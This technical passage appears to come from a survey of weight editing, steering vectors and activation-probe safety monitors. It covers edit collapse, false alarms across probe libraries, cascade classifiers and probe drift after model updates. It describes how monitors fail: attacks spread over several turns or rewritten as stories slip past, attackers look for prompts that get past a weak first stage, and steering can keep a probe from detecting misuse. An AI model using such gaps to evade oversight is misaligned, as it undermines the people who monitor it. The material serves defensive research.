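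‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

The norm of the edited matrix W grows whenever an edit replaces a value with a longer one. A larger matrix returns longer values, and the search for the next new value starts from those, so that value tends to be longer still. In measurements, the squared lengths of the old and new values both rose roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², and those of the new values rose faster. Each edit therefore multiplies ‖W‖² by a roughly constant factor. If that factor were 1.01, a thousand edits would multiply ‖W‖² by about 21,000 and ‖W‖ by about 145. The block's output then drifts away from the activations that later layers learned to process.

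The matrix also changes in direction. The singular value decomposition splits W into simple parts:

W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each part multiplies the key's component along bᵢ by σᵢ and writes the result along aᵢ. The parts with the largest σᵢ are dominant. Zhang and colleagues kept only enough of the dominant parts of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward matrices to make up 5% of the sum of the σᵢ, and the model retained about 63% of its score on four language tests. Guessing accounts for some of that, since most of these tests have only two possible answers. Random changes of a fixed size did much more damage along the dominant directions than along the weak ones.

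They then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and language scores were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. By then, the dominant directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

The timing leaves some doubt about whether the rotation caused the fall in performance. The overall similarity between the old and new dominant parts dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. The rotation could partly be a side effect of very large updates, which give a matrix new dominant directions when added to it.

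REVIVE, a repair that Zhang and colleagues propose, provides stronger evidence. It deletes every part of an update that reads from or writes to a dominant direction of the original matrix. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT scored 95.6% for edit success on CounterFact with REVIVE and 62.3% without it. This test only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers, so a ruined model scores about 50%, which makes the difference larger than it looks. REVIVE also kept the norm of the GPT-J matrix at 163, so it limits growth as well as rotation. Its success therefore doesn't show which of them causes the damage.

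Even the history term fails when the keys overlap too much. In *BetaEdit*, recording keys at the last token of the prompt instead of at the subject cut edit success on Llama 3 to 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model was ruined by the time it had 2,000. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys are very similar. Keys also overlap too much when several edits are about the same subject. An edit meant to make answers shorter has no subject, so its keys might overlap with those of every other behavioural edit in a library, although these experiments covered only facts.

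### Restricting each update

AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2024) is designed to leave existing knowledge unchanged. It multiplies each update Δ by a matrix P chosen so that PK₀ = 0. Since ΔPK₀ is then also zero, the edited weights W + ΔP return the same values as W for every key in K₀. The directions that P keeps form the *null space*.

According to *BetaEdit*, the true null space is normally empty, because ordinary text uses every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit treats directions as unused if their use falls below a small cutoff, so each edit disturbs old knowledge a little, and the disturbances add up. Across 2,000 edits, the total disturbance was often larger than MEMIT's.

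BetaEdit restores the penalty λ‖ΔK₀‖² and adds the keys of past edits to the knowledge that P protects. It recalculates P only every 1,000 edits because doing so takes a lot of computation. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, 73.2% of the edits worked on CounterFact and 96.6% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. History-aware AlphaEdit scored zero on both. BetaEdit's success on CounterFact was still down from 96.8% after 300 edits, and the share of unrelated prompts that the model completed correctly fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%.

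Norm control is simpler. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measure the typical length τ of new values on the unedited model, then rescale every later value to that length:

v_new ← τ · v_new/‖v_new‖

The new values can no longer grow with W, which breaks the feedback loop. The change takes one line of code and hardly affects single edits. With it, Llama 3 received all 20,877 CounterFact edits without a general collapse on language tests, whereas earlier locate-then-edit methods had failed by about 4,000 edits.

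That result depends on which editor the norm control is added to. The table shows roughly how many edits Llama 3 took before it collapsed. The methods PRUNE and RECT trim each update.

| Editor | Alone | With norm control |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | More than 21,000 |

Norm control did not rescue MEMIT, which suggests that growing norms are not the only problem. AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge, and of earlier edits in its history-aware form, also seems to be necessary. The benefit of norm control varies between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised AlphaEdit's success at the end of the CounterFact sequence only from 84.6% to 90.4%.

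### Making a sequence equal to one batch

MEMIT can write 10,000 facts in a single batch without ruining the model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives a sequential rule that gives the same weights as one batch. If Δⱼ is the total change after j edits and Aⱼ = Σkᵢkᵢᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ, the next total is

Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + (rⱼ₊₁ − Δⱼkⱼ₊₁)kⱼ₊₁ᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹

The residual r comes from the original weights, so the developer has to keep a copy of them. The term Δⱼkⱼ₊₁ is the change that earlier edits have already made for the new key. Subtracting it means each edit writes only the change that is still missing. The history-aware rule lacks this correction.

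The paper proves limits on how far the weights can move if keys and residuals stay bounded. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits under the simple rule and with its logarithm under the history-aware rule, but under the new rule it is constant. In a one-number example, let every key and residual be 1 and let λK₀K₀ᵀ be 1. The total changes are then:

| Edits | Simple rule | History-aware | Batch-equivalent |
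|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

This is a worst case because all the edits share one key. But the assumption of bounded residuals fails near collapse, when residuals grow along with the weights. Growth can then be much faster than these limits allow, as expected from the feedback loop.

On Qwen3-8B, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had 98.8% success after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while MMLU fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Success on paraphrased prompts was much lower, at 54.4% and 49.0%.

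Rounding errors add up when the weights and the inverse matrix are updated recursively, and this method had only 81.2% success after 10,000 edits. Another method keeps two running sums, Aⱼ and Bⱼ = Σrᵢkᵢᵀ, and uses them to compute the new weights from the original weights each time, as W₀ + BⱼAⱼ⁻¹. It exactly matched applying all the edits in one batch.

This version is also the most useful for maintaining a library. The order of the edits no longer affects the result, because the sums are the same in any order. A developer who also saved each edit's key and residual could remove an edit by subtracting its contribution from both sums and recomputing the weights. That follows from the formula, but the experiments only added edits.

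The sequential rule is exactly equivalent to a batch edit for a single layer, or for several layers that the method treats independently. MEMIT's original procedure spreads an edit over several layers, and changing an early layer alters the keys in later ones. There, the sequential rule scored 89.7% or 93.8% on CounterFact, depending on how it computed the target values, compared with 92.1% for a batch edit.

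### Perfect edits in a ruined model

A model can collapse after many edits without the usual tests showing it. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested five pairings of a model and an editing method, making 1,000 edits in each with published settings for the methods. In three of them, accuracy on MMLU fell to about the 25% expected from guessing: AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral-7B-Instruct (24.3%) and an aggressively tuned LoRA on the same Mistral model (21.3%). Throughout, edit success stayed at 1.00 and the standard check on unrelated facts looked normal.

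Edit success can be misleading because the test typically compares two given answers. A model that can no longer answer exam questions may still assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so developers need to test its capabilities separately.

On Qwen, MEMIT lowered MMLU only from 62.8% to 60.5%. The AlphaEdit failure is harder to interpret, because the method worked for Liu, Zhu and colleagues in a set-up that looks almost the same. They made about 19,000 ZsRE edits to a Qwen2.5-7B model, with 97.3% success and no loss on unrelated questions. Anand estimated K₀K₀ᵀ, the matrix AlphaEdit uses to choose which directions are safe, from 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000. The smaller sample may have contributed to the failure, but neither paper tests this.

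Anand also found damage in models that did not collapse. The test used 174 facts that nobody had edited. For each one, Qwen read a passage and had to choose between the answer it remembered and a competing one:

M = log P(competing answer) − log P(remembered answer)

Some passages agreed with the remembered answer. Others presented the competing answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a false claim with unsupported authority. A model that weighs evidence well should have a large |M| when its choice is right and a small |M| when it is unsure. To measure this, Anand sorted the decisions by |M| and calculated the error rate as the model answered more of them, starting with the most confident. The area under the resulting error-rate curve is larger when confidence is a worse guide to accuracy.

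| Change to Qwen | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Mild random noise | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Severe random noise | 37.3% | 26.0 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 edits with gentle LoRA | 62.8% | 29.0 | 0.107 |

MEMIT is a more convincing case than the gentle LoRA, which the paper emphasises because it left MMLU unchanged. MEMIT caused more harm than the severe noise, even though it barely raised perplexity and lowered MMLU by only about two points. The gentle LoRA tripled perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much did nearly as much harm.

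The model also got worse at answering questions from retrieved documents. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after the MEMIT edits and to 47.1% after the gentle LoRA. This was a stress test, since every question came with one correct document, one outdated document and one adversarial document.

Two further results make this kind of damage hard to manage. When gentle LoRA applied the same 1,000 edits to Mistral in three different orders, the area increased by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. On Qwen, MEMIT's damage was spread over the five matrices it had changed. Removing any one of the five changes undid only about half of the effect, and applying any one alone did almost nothing, so a developer who tested them one at a time would not find a faulty layer.

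### Keeping edits outside the main weights

Some editors leave the original weights alone and store edits separately, so the edits cannot pile up in W. Each needs a gate to decide when an edit applies:

- *GRACE* stores pairs of activations. When the model's activation at one layer is close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces it with the stored value.
- *SERAC* keeps edits in an external memory. A trained classifier sends related questions to a second, smaller model that uses the memory, and all others to the main model.
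- *WISE* trains a side copy of some weights on the edits and chooses between it and the original according to the input.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compares them on Llama 3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The last column is the share of unrelated prompts that the model completed correctly, which is low even before editing.

| Editor | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
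|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100% | 13.8% | 21.6% |
| SERAC | 0% | 0% | 21.6% |
| WISE | 97.2% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | 92.5% | 71.4% | 20.8% |

GRACE preserves the model by applying its edits very narrowly. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same with single edits on Llama 3.1 8B. GRACE scored 99.9% on the edited statements and left unrelated answers almost unchanged, but it scored 51.9% on questions that depended on the edited fact, compared with 51.8% for the unedited model.

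SERAC scored 83.7% on those related questions, much better than GRACE, but it kept only 84.3% of unrelated answers. When it failed completely after 10,000 edits, its score on unrelated prompts matched GRACE's, which suggests that its gate never opened. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on their own large dataset and found it generalised much less well when they trained it on only one subject area.

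GRACE also did poorly in a more realistic test. Yang and colleagues put task instructions before each question, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had another language model judge the answer. Earlier studies had often given the model the correct previous words and cut its output to the length of the right answer. After 1,000 sequential edits, GRACE kept every unrelated answer unchanged but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. An added instruction can move the activation away from the stored key, and GRACE often continued with wrong or irrelevant text after giving the right answer.

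WISE scored between 6% and 20% in that test, depending on the model, while MEMIT scored close to zero when it applied the edits one at a time. Plain fine-tuning had the best result, averaging 40.5%, but it preserved at most about a fifth of the unrelated answers. The successes reported for 10,000 or 20,000 edits come from easier tests, so the same edits might do much worse in ordinary use.

### What carries over to steering vectors

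When edits have similar keys, their updates accumulate in the weights, and similar steering vectors add up to a longer vector than their developer intended. Limiting the length of each new value or vector helps less with steering vectors. An edit replaces the old value for its key, so a limit on new values eventually limits the size of W. Steering vectors are added together, so a hundred short ones can still have a long sum.

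The feedback loop does not normally affect steering vectors. A developer usually computes each one on the unsteered model, so the vectors already in a library do not make the next one longer. The exception is when a developer trains vectors in sequence, as Hoppe and colleagues did.

Weight edits differ from steering vectors most in how order and removal work. The sum of several steering vectors at one layer is the same in any order, and the original model returns as soon as the software stops adding them. The result of sequential weight edits usually depends on their order. Someone who saves every update can subtract them all and recover the original weights, apart from rounding. The saved updates take little space, because an update for one fact in one matrix is the product of two vectors, which together take about 74 KB for a matrix in Llama 3 8B at 32-bit precision. But subtracting only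 edit 20 out of 500 leaves 480 later edits that the editor computed with edit 20 in place.

Projecting a steering direction out of a weight matrix W, unlike making a MEMIT edit, can never increase the norm of W. Two such projections give the same result in either order if their directions are perpendicular. Amplifications written into the weights can compound, however. Ten edits that each amplify the same direction by 10% multiply the component of W along it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

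A library of 100 factual edits would be well below the 400 at which MEMIT collapsed on Llama 3. A hundred behavioural edits could be much riskier, since their keys may overlap and each behaviour may need many keys. In both cases, it is safest to keep the original weights and each edit's data, and to rebuild all the edits together whenever one changes. Later fine-tuning can still weaken the edits.

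## Running many probes at once, and alongside steering

Probes only read a model's activations, so fifty probes running at once each give the same score they would give alone. Steering vectors and edits change the model's computation, and their effects can accumulate. Probes also need little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Fifty such probes would use about 0.2% as much computation as the classifier.

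When a probe fires, the system may block the answer, switch the user to a weaker model or queue the conversation for review. With fifty probes running, a false alarm from just one is enough to do this to a harmless prompt.

### False alarms across a library

Suppose each of 50 probes flags 1% of harmless prompts, independently of the others. The chance that none of them flags a given harmless prompt is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so 39.5% of harmless prompts get at least one flag. To keep that share at 1%, each probe can flag only 1 − 0.99^(1/50) of harmless prompts, or about 0.02%.

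Related probes, like related gates, are likely to misfire on the same prompts. The table shows how correlation changes the result when scores are normally distributed and each probe still flags 1%.

| Correlation between any two probes' scores | Harmless prompts flagged by at least one of 50 | Harmless prompts flagged by both of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |

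Harmless prompts average 0.5 alarms each in every row. With a million harmless prompts a day, that is 500,000 alarms. Correlation between probes doesn't reduce reviewers' work if they handle each alarm separately. If they handle each flagged prompt once, they have 395,000 cases a day with independent probes and 10,000 with perfectly correlated ones.

Correlation has the opposite effect on rules that require agreement, such as blocking an answer only when two probes both fire. If the two probes were independent, this rule would misfire on one harmless prompt in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.5, it misfires 13 times as often. Agreement between probes trained on similar data is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent probes.

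Moderate correlation between probes also barely loosens the thresholds. At a correlation of 0.5, each of the 50 probes could flag about 0.03% of harmless prompts instead of 0.02%, because very high scores coincide much less often than ordinary ones. A developer who doesn't know the correlations can divide the acceptable overall false-alarm rate by the number of probes. This is always safe, since the share of prompts with an alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual rates.

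### What a stricter threshold costs in detection

Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, and its scores for harmful and harmless prompts are both normally distributed with the same spread. Measured in standard deviations above the average harmless score, the threshold is 2.33 and the average harmful score is 3.61. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.02% raises the threshold to 3.54, and the probe then catches only 53% of harmful prompts, although its AUROC is still 0.995.

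For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for production use (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They plot the detection rate against the logarithm of the false-positive rate and measure the area between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. The bottom of that range is still five times the 0.02% that each of 50 probes would need.

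Setting such a threshold also takes a lot of data, because only about 10 in 50,000 harmless prompts should score above it. But probes don't all need the same false-alarm rate. A developer could allow more false alarms from the probe for biological weapons than from the one for spam. They could also replace several related probes with one.

### Long inputs

A long prompt creates the same problem for a single probe, as Google DeepMind found with its probes for detecting cyber misuse of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long prompts made by adding whole code repositories to a harmless coding request or an attack. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

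| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The first probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a few harmful sentences among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely change the result. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still computes an average, so it has the same problem.

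Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but any stretch of text can then cause a false alarm, so false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer, just as they do when more probes are run. The linear probe that used the peak of a moving average flagged 1% of short harmless prompts and nearly 14% of long ones.

Kramár and colleagues selected a design that passes the activations through a small neural network, computes an attention-weighted average in every window of 10 consecutive tokens, and takes the highest average. This compromise means a short harmful passage can still stand out, while a single odd token has less influence. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at ones that use maximums. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training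 on short ones.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Its overall error was only 2.64% because that figure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but a probe can then have a low overall error and still miss many attacks.

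### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade makes a cheap probe more accurate by sending its uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues accept prompts that score below a lower threshold, flag those above an upper one, and send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. They also estimate that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

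In the simpler cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage can clear a prompt but not condemn it. The cost is

total cost = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of harmless prompts that reach the second. If the probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model, the second classifier adds 25% and f is 5%, the total is 1.35%.

Because the second stage can remove false alarms, the first-stage probe can use a much looser threshold than it could alone. The second stage can't catch attacks that the probe clears, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may look for prompts that reliably get past the weaker first stage.

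### Anthropic's production classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all layers of the model and updates its score as the answer appears. During training, the developers averaged its scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to tokens that looked most harmful. This penalised confident false alarms and let the probe score the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless.

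When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, and the probe's and classifier's scores on attacks were also less correlated than the two classifiers' scores.

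Anthropic tried the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, which also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

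The comparison of four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows that the probe did not cause the drop in refusals. Computation is measured relative to the first design.

| Design | Computation | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
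| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe refused slightly more queries than the one without. The probe clearly reduces compute, and it may also make the system harder to attack, but the last figure in the third column is based on only one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

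These figures cover one domain. If 50 probes each escalated 5.5% of traffic independently, 94% of exchanges would go to a second stage, and the average across all exchanges would be 2.75 escalations. A large probe library would therefore need much stricter first-stage thresholds, or one second-stage model that checks for every kind of misuse in a single call.

Anthropic has since changed how cautious its classifiers are from one release to the next. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't specify whether that classifier includes a probe. Because Fable 5.1 has greater abilities, Anthropic gave its safeguards against cyber misuse a wide safety margin. As a result, they trigger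 more often than Opus 5's, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

Switching models is milder than refusing, but it has side effects. When Anthropic ran its behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with switching enabled, several scores got slightly worse because a less well-aligned model had taken over part of the conversation.

### How steering shifts a probe's score

Probes do not disturb each other, but a steering vector can disturb all of them. The shift in a linear probe's score is exactly α(w·v) only at the layer where the vector enters. For a probe at a later layer, let F stand for everything the model computes in between. For a small push,

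F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of F's derivatives at h. The score then changes by about α(w·Jv). J depends on the prompt, so steering can spread the later probe's scores out as well as shift them.

The next table shows what a constant shift does to normally distributed scores. The detection column is for the probe that catches 90% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Shift in standard deviations | False positives, 1% threshold | Detection, 1% threshold | False positives, 0.02% threshold |
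|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 78% | 0.003% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 0.02% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 96% | 0.12% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 99% | 0.56% |

Raising a probe's scores by half a standard deviation multiplies its false positives by 3.4 at the looser threshold and by about 6 at the stricter one. A large library needs strict thresholds, so it is more sensitive to steering. Shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. If a vector raises the scores of 25 independent probes by half a standard deviation and lowers those of another 25 equally, the share of harmless prompts that trigger an alarm rises from 1% to about 3%.

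Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, centre on zero and vary equally in every direction, and the steering push is 30% as long as a typical activation. A cosine as small as 0.026 between w and v would then shift the probe's score by half a standard deviation. The typical cosine between two random directions, 0.016, would shift it by 0.3 standard deviations. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the shift could be smaller or larger.

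The effect is far greater when the probe and the vector concern the same behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a single unit vector for both. At a strength of 1, a difference-of-means vector moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses this scale. In the example above, adding the vector at this strength would make a linear probe at that layer flag 90% of harmless prompts, while subtracting it would cut detection of harmful prompts from 90% to 1%. A developer who steers a model away from a type of misuse could therefore prevent the probe for that misuse from detecting it.

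AUROC would not reveal either failure if steering shifted every prompt's score by the same amount, because the order of the scores would stay the same. If a gate steers only some prompts, the order can change too.

The effect of steering on a probe also depends on how the probe combines tokens. If a developer steers only four tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, a probe at the same layer that averages over all the tokens shifts by 0.4% of what it would if every token were steered. A probe that takes the highest token score could fire because of a single steered token.

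### Measurements on steered models

Few, if any, published studies appear to have measured a monitoring probe's false-positive rate while a steering vector was running. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) come close in *Steering Awareness*. They fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of additions for concepts it had not trained on, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

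Their analysis of Gemma 2 9B supports the idea of a propagated shift. They added vectors at layer 28 and measured the resulting change at layer 41, the last layer. A single linear map plus a constant, fitted on 140 concepts, predicted the direction of that change for 28 other concepts with an average cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the original vector. Prediction worked nearly as well on the model without the fine-tuning, so the pattern does not depend on training a model to notice steering.

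Fonseca Rivera and Africa then added the predicted change directly at layer 41. The model's probability of reporting an addition was 0.503, almost the same as with ordinary steering at layer 28 (0.502). Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326. A developer who checks w·v for a probe many layers after the steering is therefore using the wrong vector, and needs an estimate of Jv instead. These experiments added one vector at one token, so they don't show how well such a map would work for several vectors applied throughout an answer.

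A change in a probe's score also doesn't prove that the behaviour changed. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to steer models to admit when a hint had influenced their answer. Across four kinds of hint, how well a probe detected these admissions was unrelated to how well steering produced them. When steering raises a probe's score, the developer has to examine the answers to find out whether the behaviour changed or the probe is only responding to the added vector.

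As with gates, the simplest way to keep steering from distorting probe scores is to read each probe before any steering acts. But a probe that judges the answer has to run while steering is active. If that probe is linear, reads the layer where the software adds the steering vector, and averages over tokens that all receive the same addition, the software can subtract α(w·v) from its score, where α is the steering strength, w is the probe's weight vector and v is the steering vector. This removes the shift completely if no other vector acts at an earlier layer, because attention carries the steering effect to other tokens only in later layers. For probes at later layers, the developer would have to set thresholds on steered text, and possibly a separate set for each combination of vectors in use.

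## What a model update does to stored probes

A model update can shift a probe's scores as steering can, but it affects every prompt, and nobody chooses the direction of the shift. The probe may stop ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. Or it may rank them as well as before, but its old threshold may produce far more or far fewer alarms.

### Frozen probes on updated models

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then ran them unchanged on updated versions of the same models. Three of the probes detected harmful requests, personal data and high-stakes situations. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe.

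Five of the twelve updates Duan tested were quantization methods. Another six came from three LoRA adapters, each tested both attached to the model and merged into its weights. The adapters were trained for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal data. The twelfth update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

With six layers and five random training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 test cases, or *cells*. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

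| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, attached | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve the model's outputs, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, as expected, since the arithmetic is the same either way. QLoRA did the most damage, even though 4-bit quantization alone did little. But the QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, so comparing it with the average of three LoRA adapters doesn't isolate the effect of quantization.

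The type of probe mattered about as much as the type of update:

| Probe | AUROC before update | Median change | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because they include the quantized models. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the personal-data probe must have had a large drop in at least 82% of its fine-tuning cells. Duan suggests that this probe relies on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad concept such as harm. Some of the adapters were also trained to handle personal data differently. But safety training hardly affected the refusal-compliance probe,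 so retraining a behaviour does not always break the probe for it.

At these average rates, a library of 50 similar probes would have about one large drop after quantization and about 22 after a LoRA fine-tune. Both figures are extrapolated from a narrow base, since the 2,520 cells come from only 21 updated models and the fine-tuning results come from eight training runs, four on each original model.

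### The signal survives but its direction moves

A probe can fail because the updated model no longer represents the property, or because it represents the property along a different direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the activations.

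After an update, a stored probe can fail to detect information that is still in the activations. As a simple model, suppose the update turns each activation h into Rh, where R is a rotation, which preserves all the information in h. The old probe still uses the direction w and computes w·(Rh), but the right direction for the new model is Rw, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h.

Even a large rotation may do little harm to a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models (models trained only to continue text) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two models built from the same base, a chat model and a distilled reasoning model. Developers made the distilled model by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

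Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. It rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. On prompts from another source, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

AUROC is fairly insensitive to rotation. If safe and unsafe scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

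AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In the simplest case, a rotation by an angle θ reduces d to d·cos θ. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d = 2.09. Rotating by 30° leaves 87% of that, or 1.81, and AUROC falls only to 0.90.

The probes lost even less separation than this formula predicts. On the distilled models, they kept 88% to 98% of it, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to w, where it cannot affect the score. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. A developer therefore can't use the angle between the old and new directions to decide whether a probe still works.

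### Realignment and prediction

If the direction has moved, realignment may make the old probe usable again. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a matrix A that approximately maps the updated model's activation h′ to the old model's activation h. The old probe then scores Ah′ instead of h′. Each matrix is specific to one update and one layer, so every probe that reads that layer can share it.

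Duan tested realignment on a selected grid of 216 cells. The old probe still worked well enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, a lenient standard that typical results far exceeded. The personal-data probe, originally at 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, and the probe for harmful requests, originally at 0.951, returned to between 0.954 and 0.958. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made performance much worse.

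Real updates also stretch some directions and shrink others. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. A linear map plus a constant restored them in all nine cases, but the map's rotation alone recovered only about half of the change.

Duan also tried to predict which probes an update would damage, so that developers could check those first. The predictor uses facts available before testing the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes are in the old activations. When Duan held out a family of updates, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model the predictor had not seen, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the table, so a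 developer with a new model would gain little from using the predictor instead.

### A good ranking with too many alarms

Duan recorded AUROC and the detection rate at fixed false-positive rates, but not how the false-positive rate changes when the threshold stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026) measured that change in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* for 16 updates between public models. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which makes 18 update-dataset pairs.

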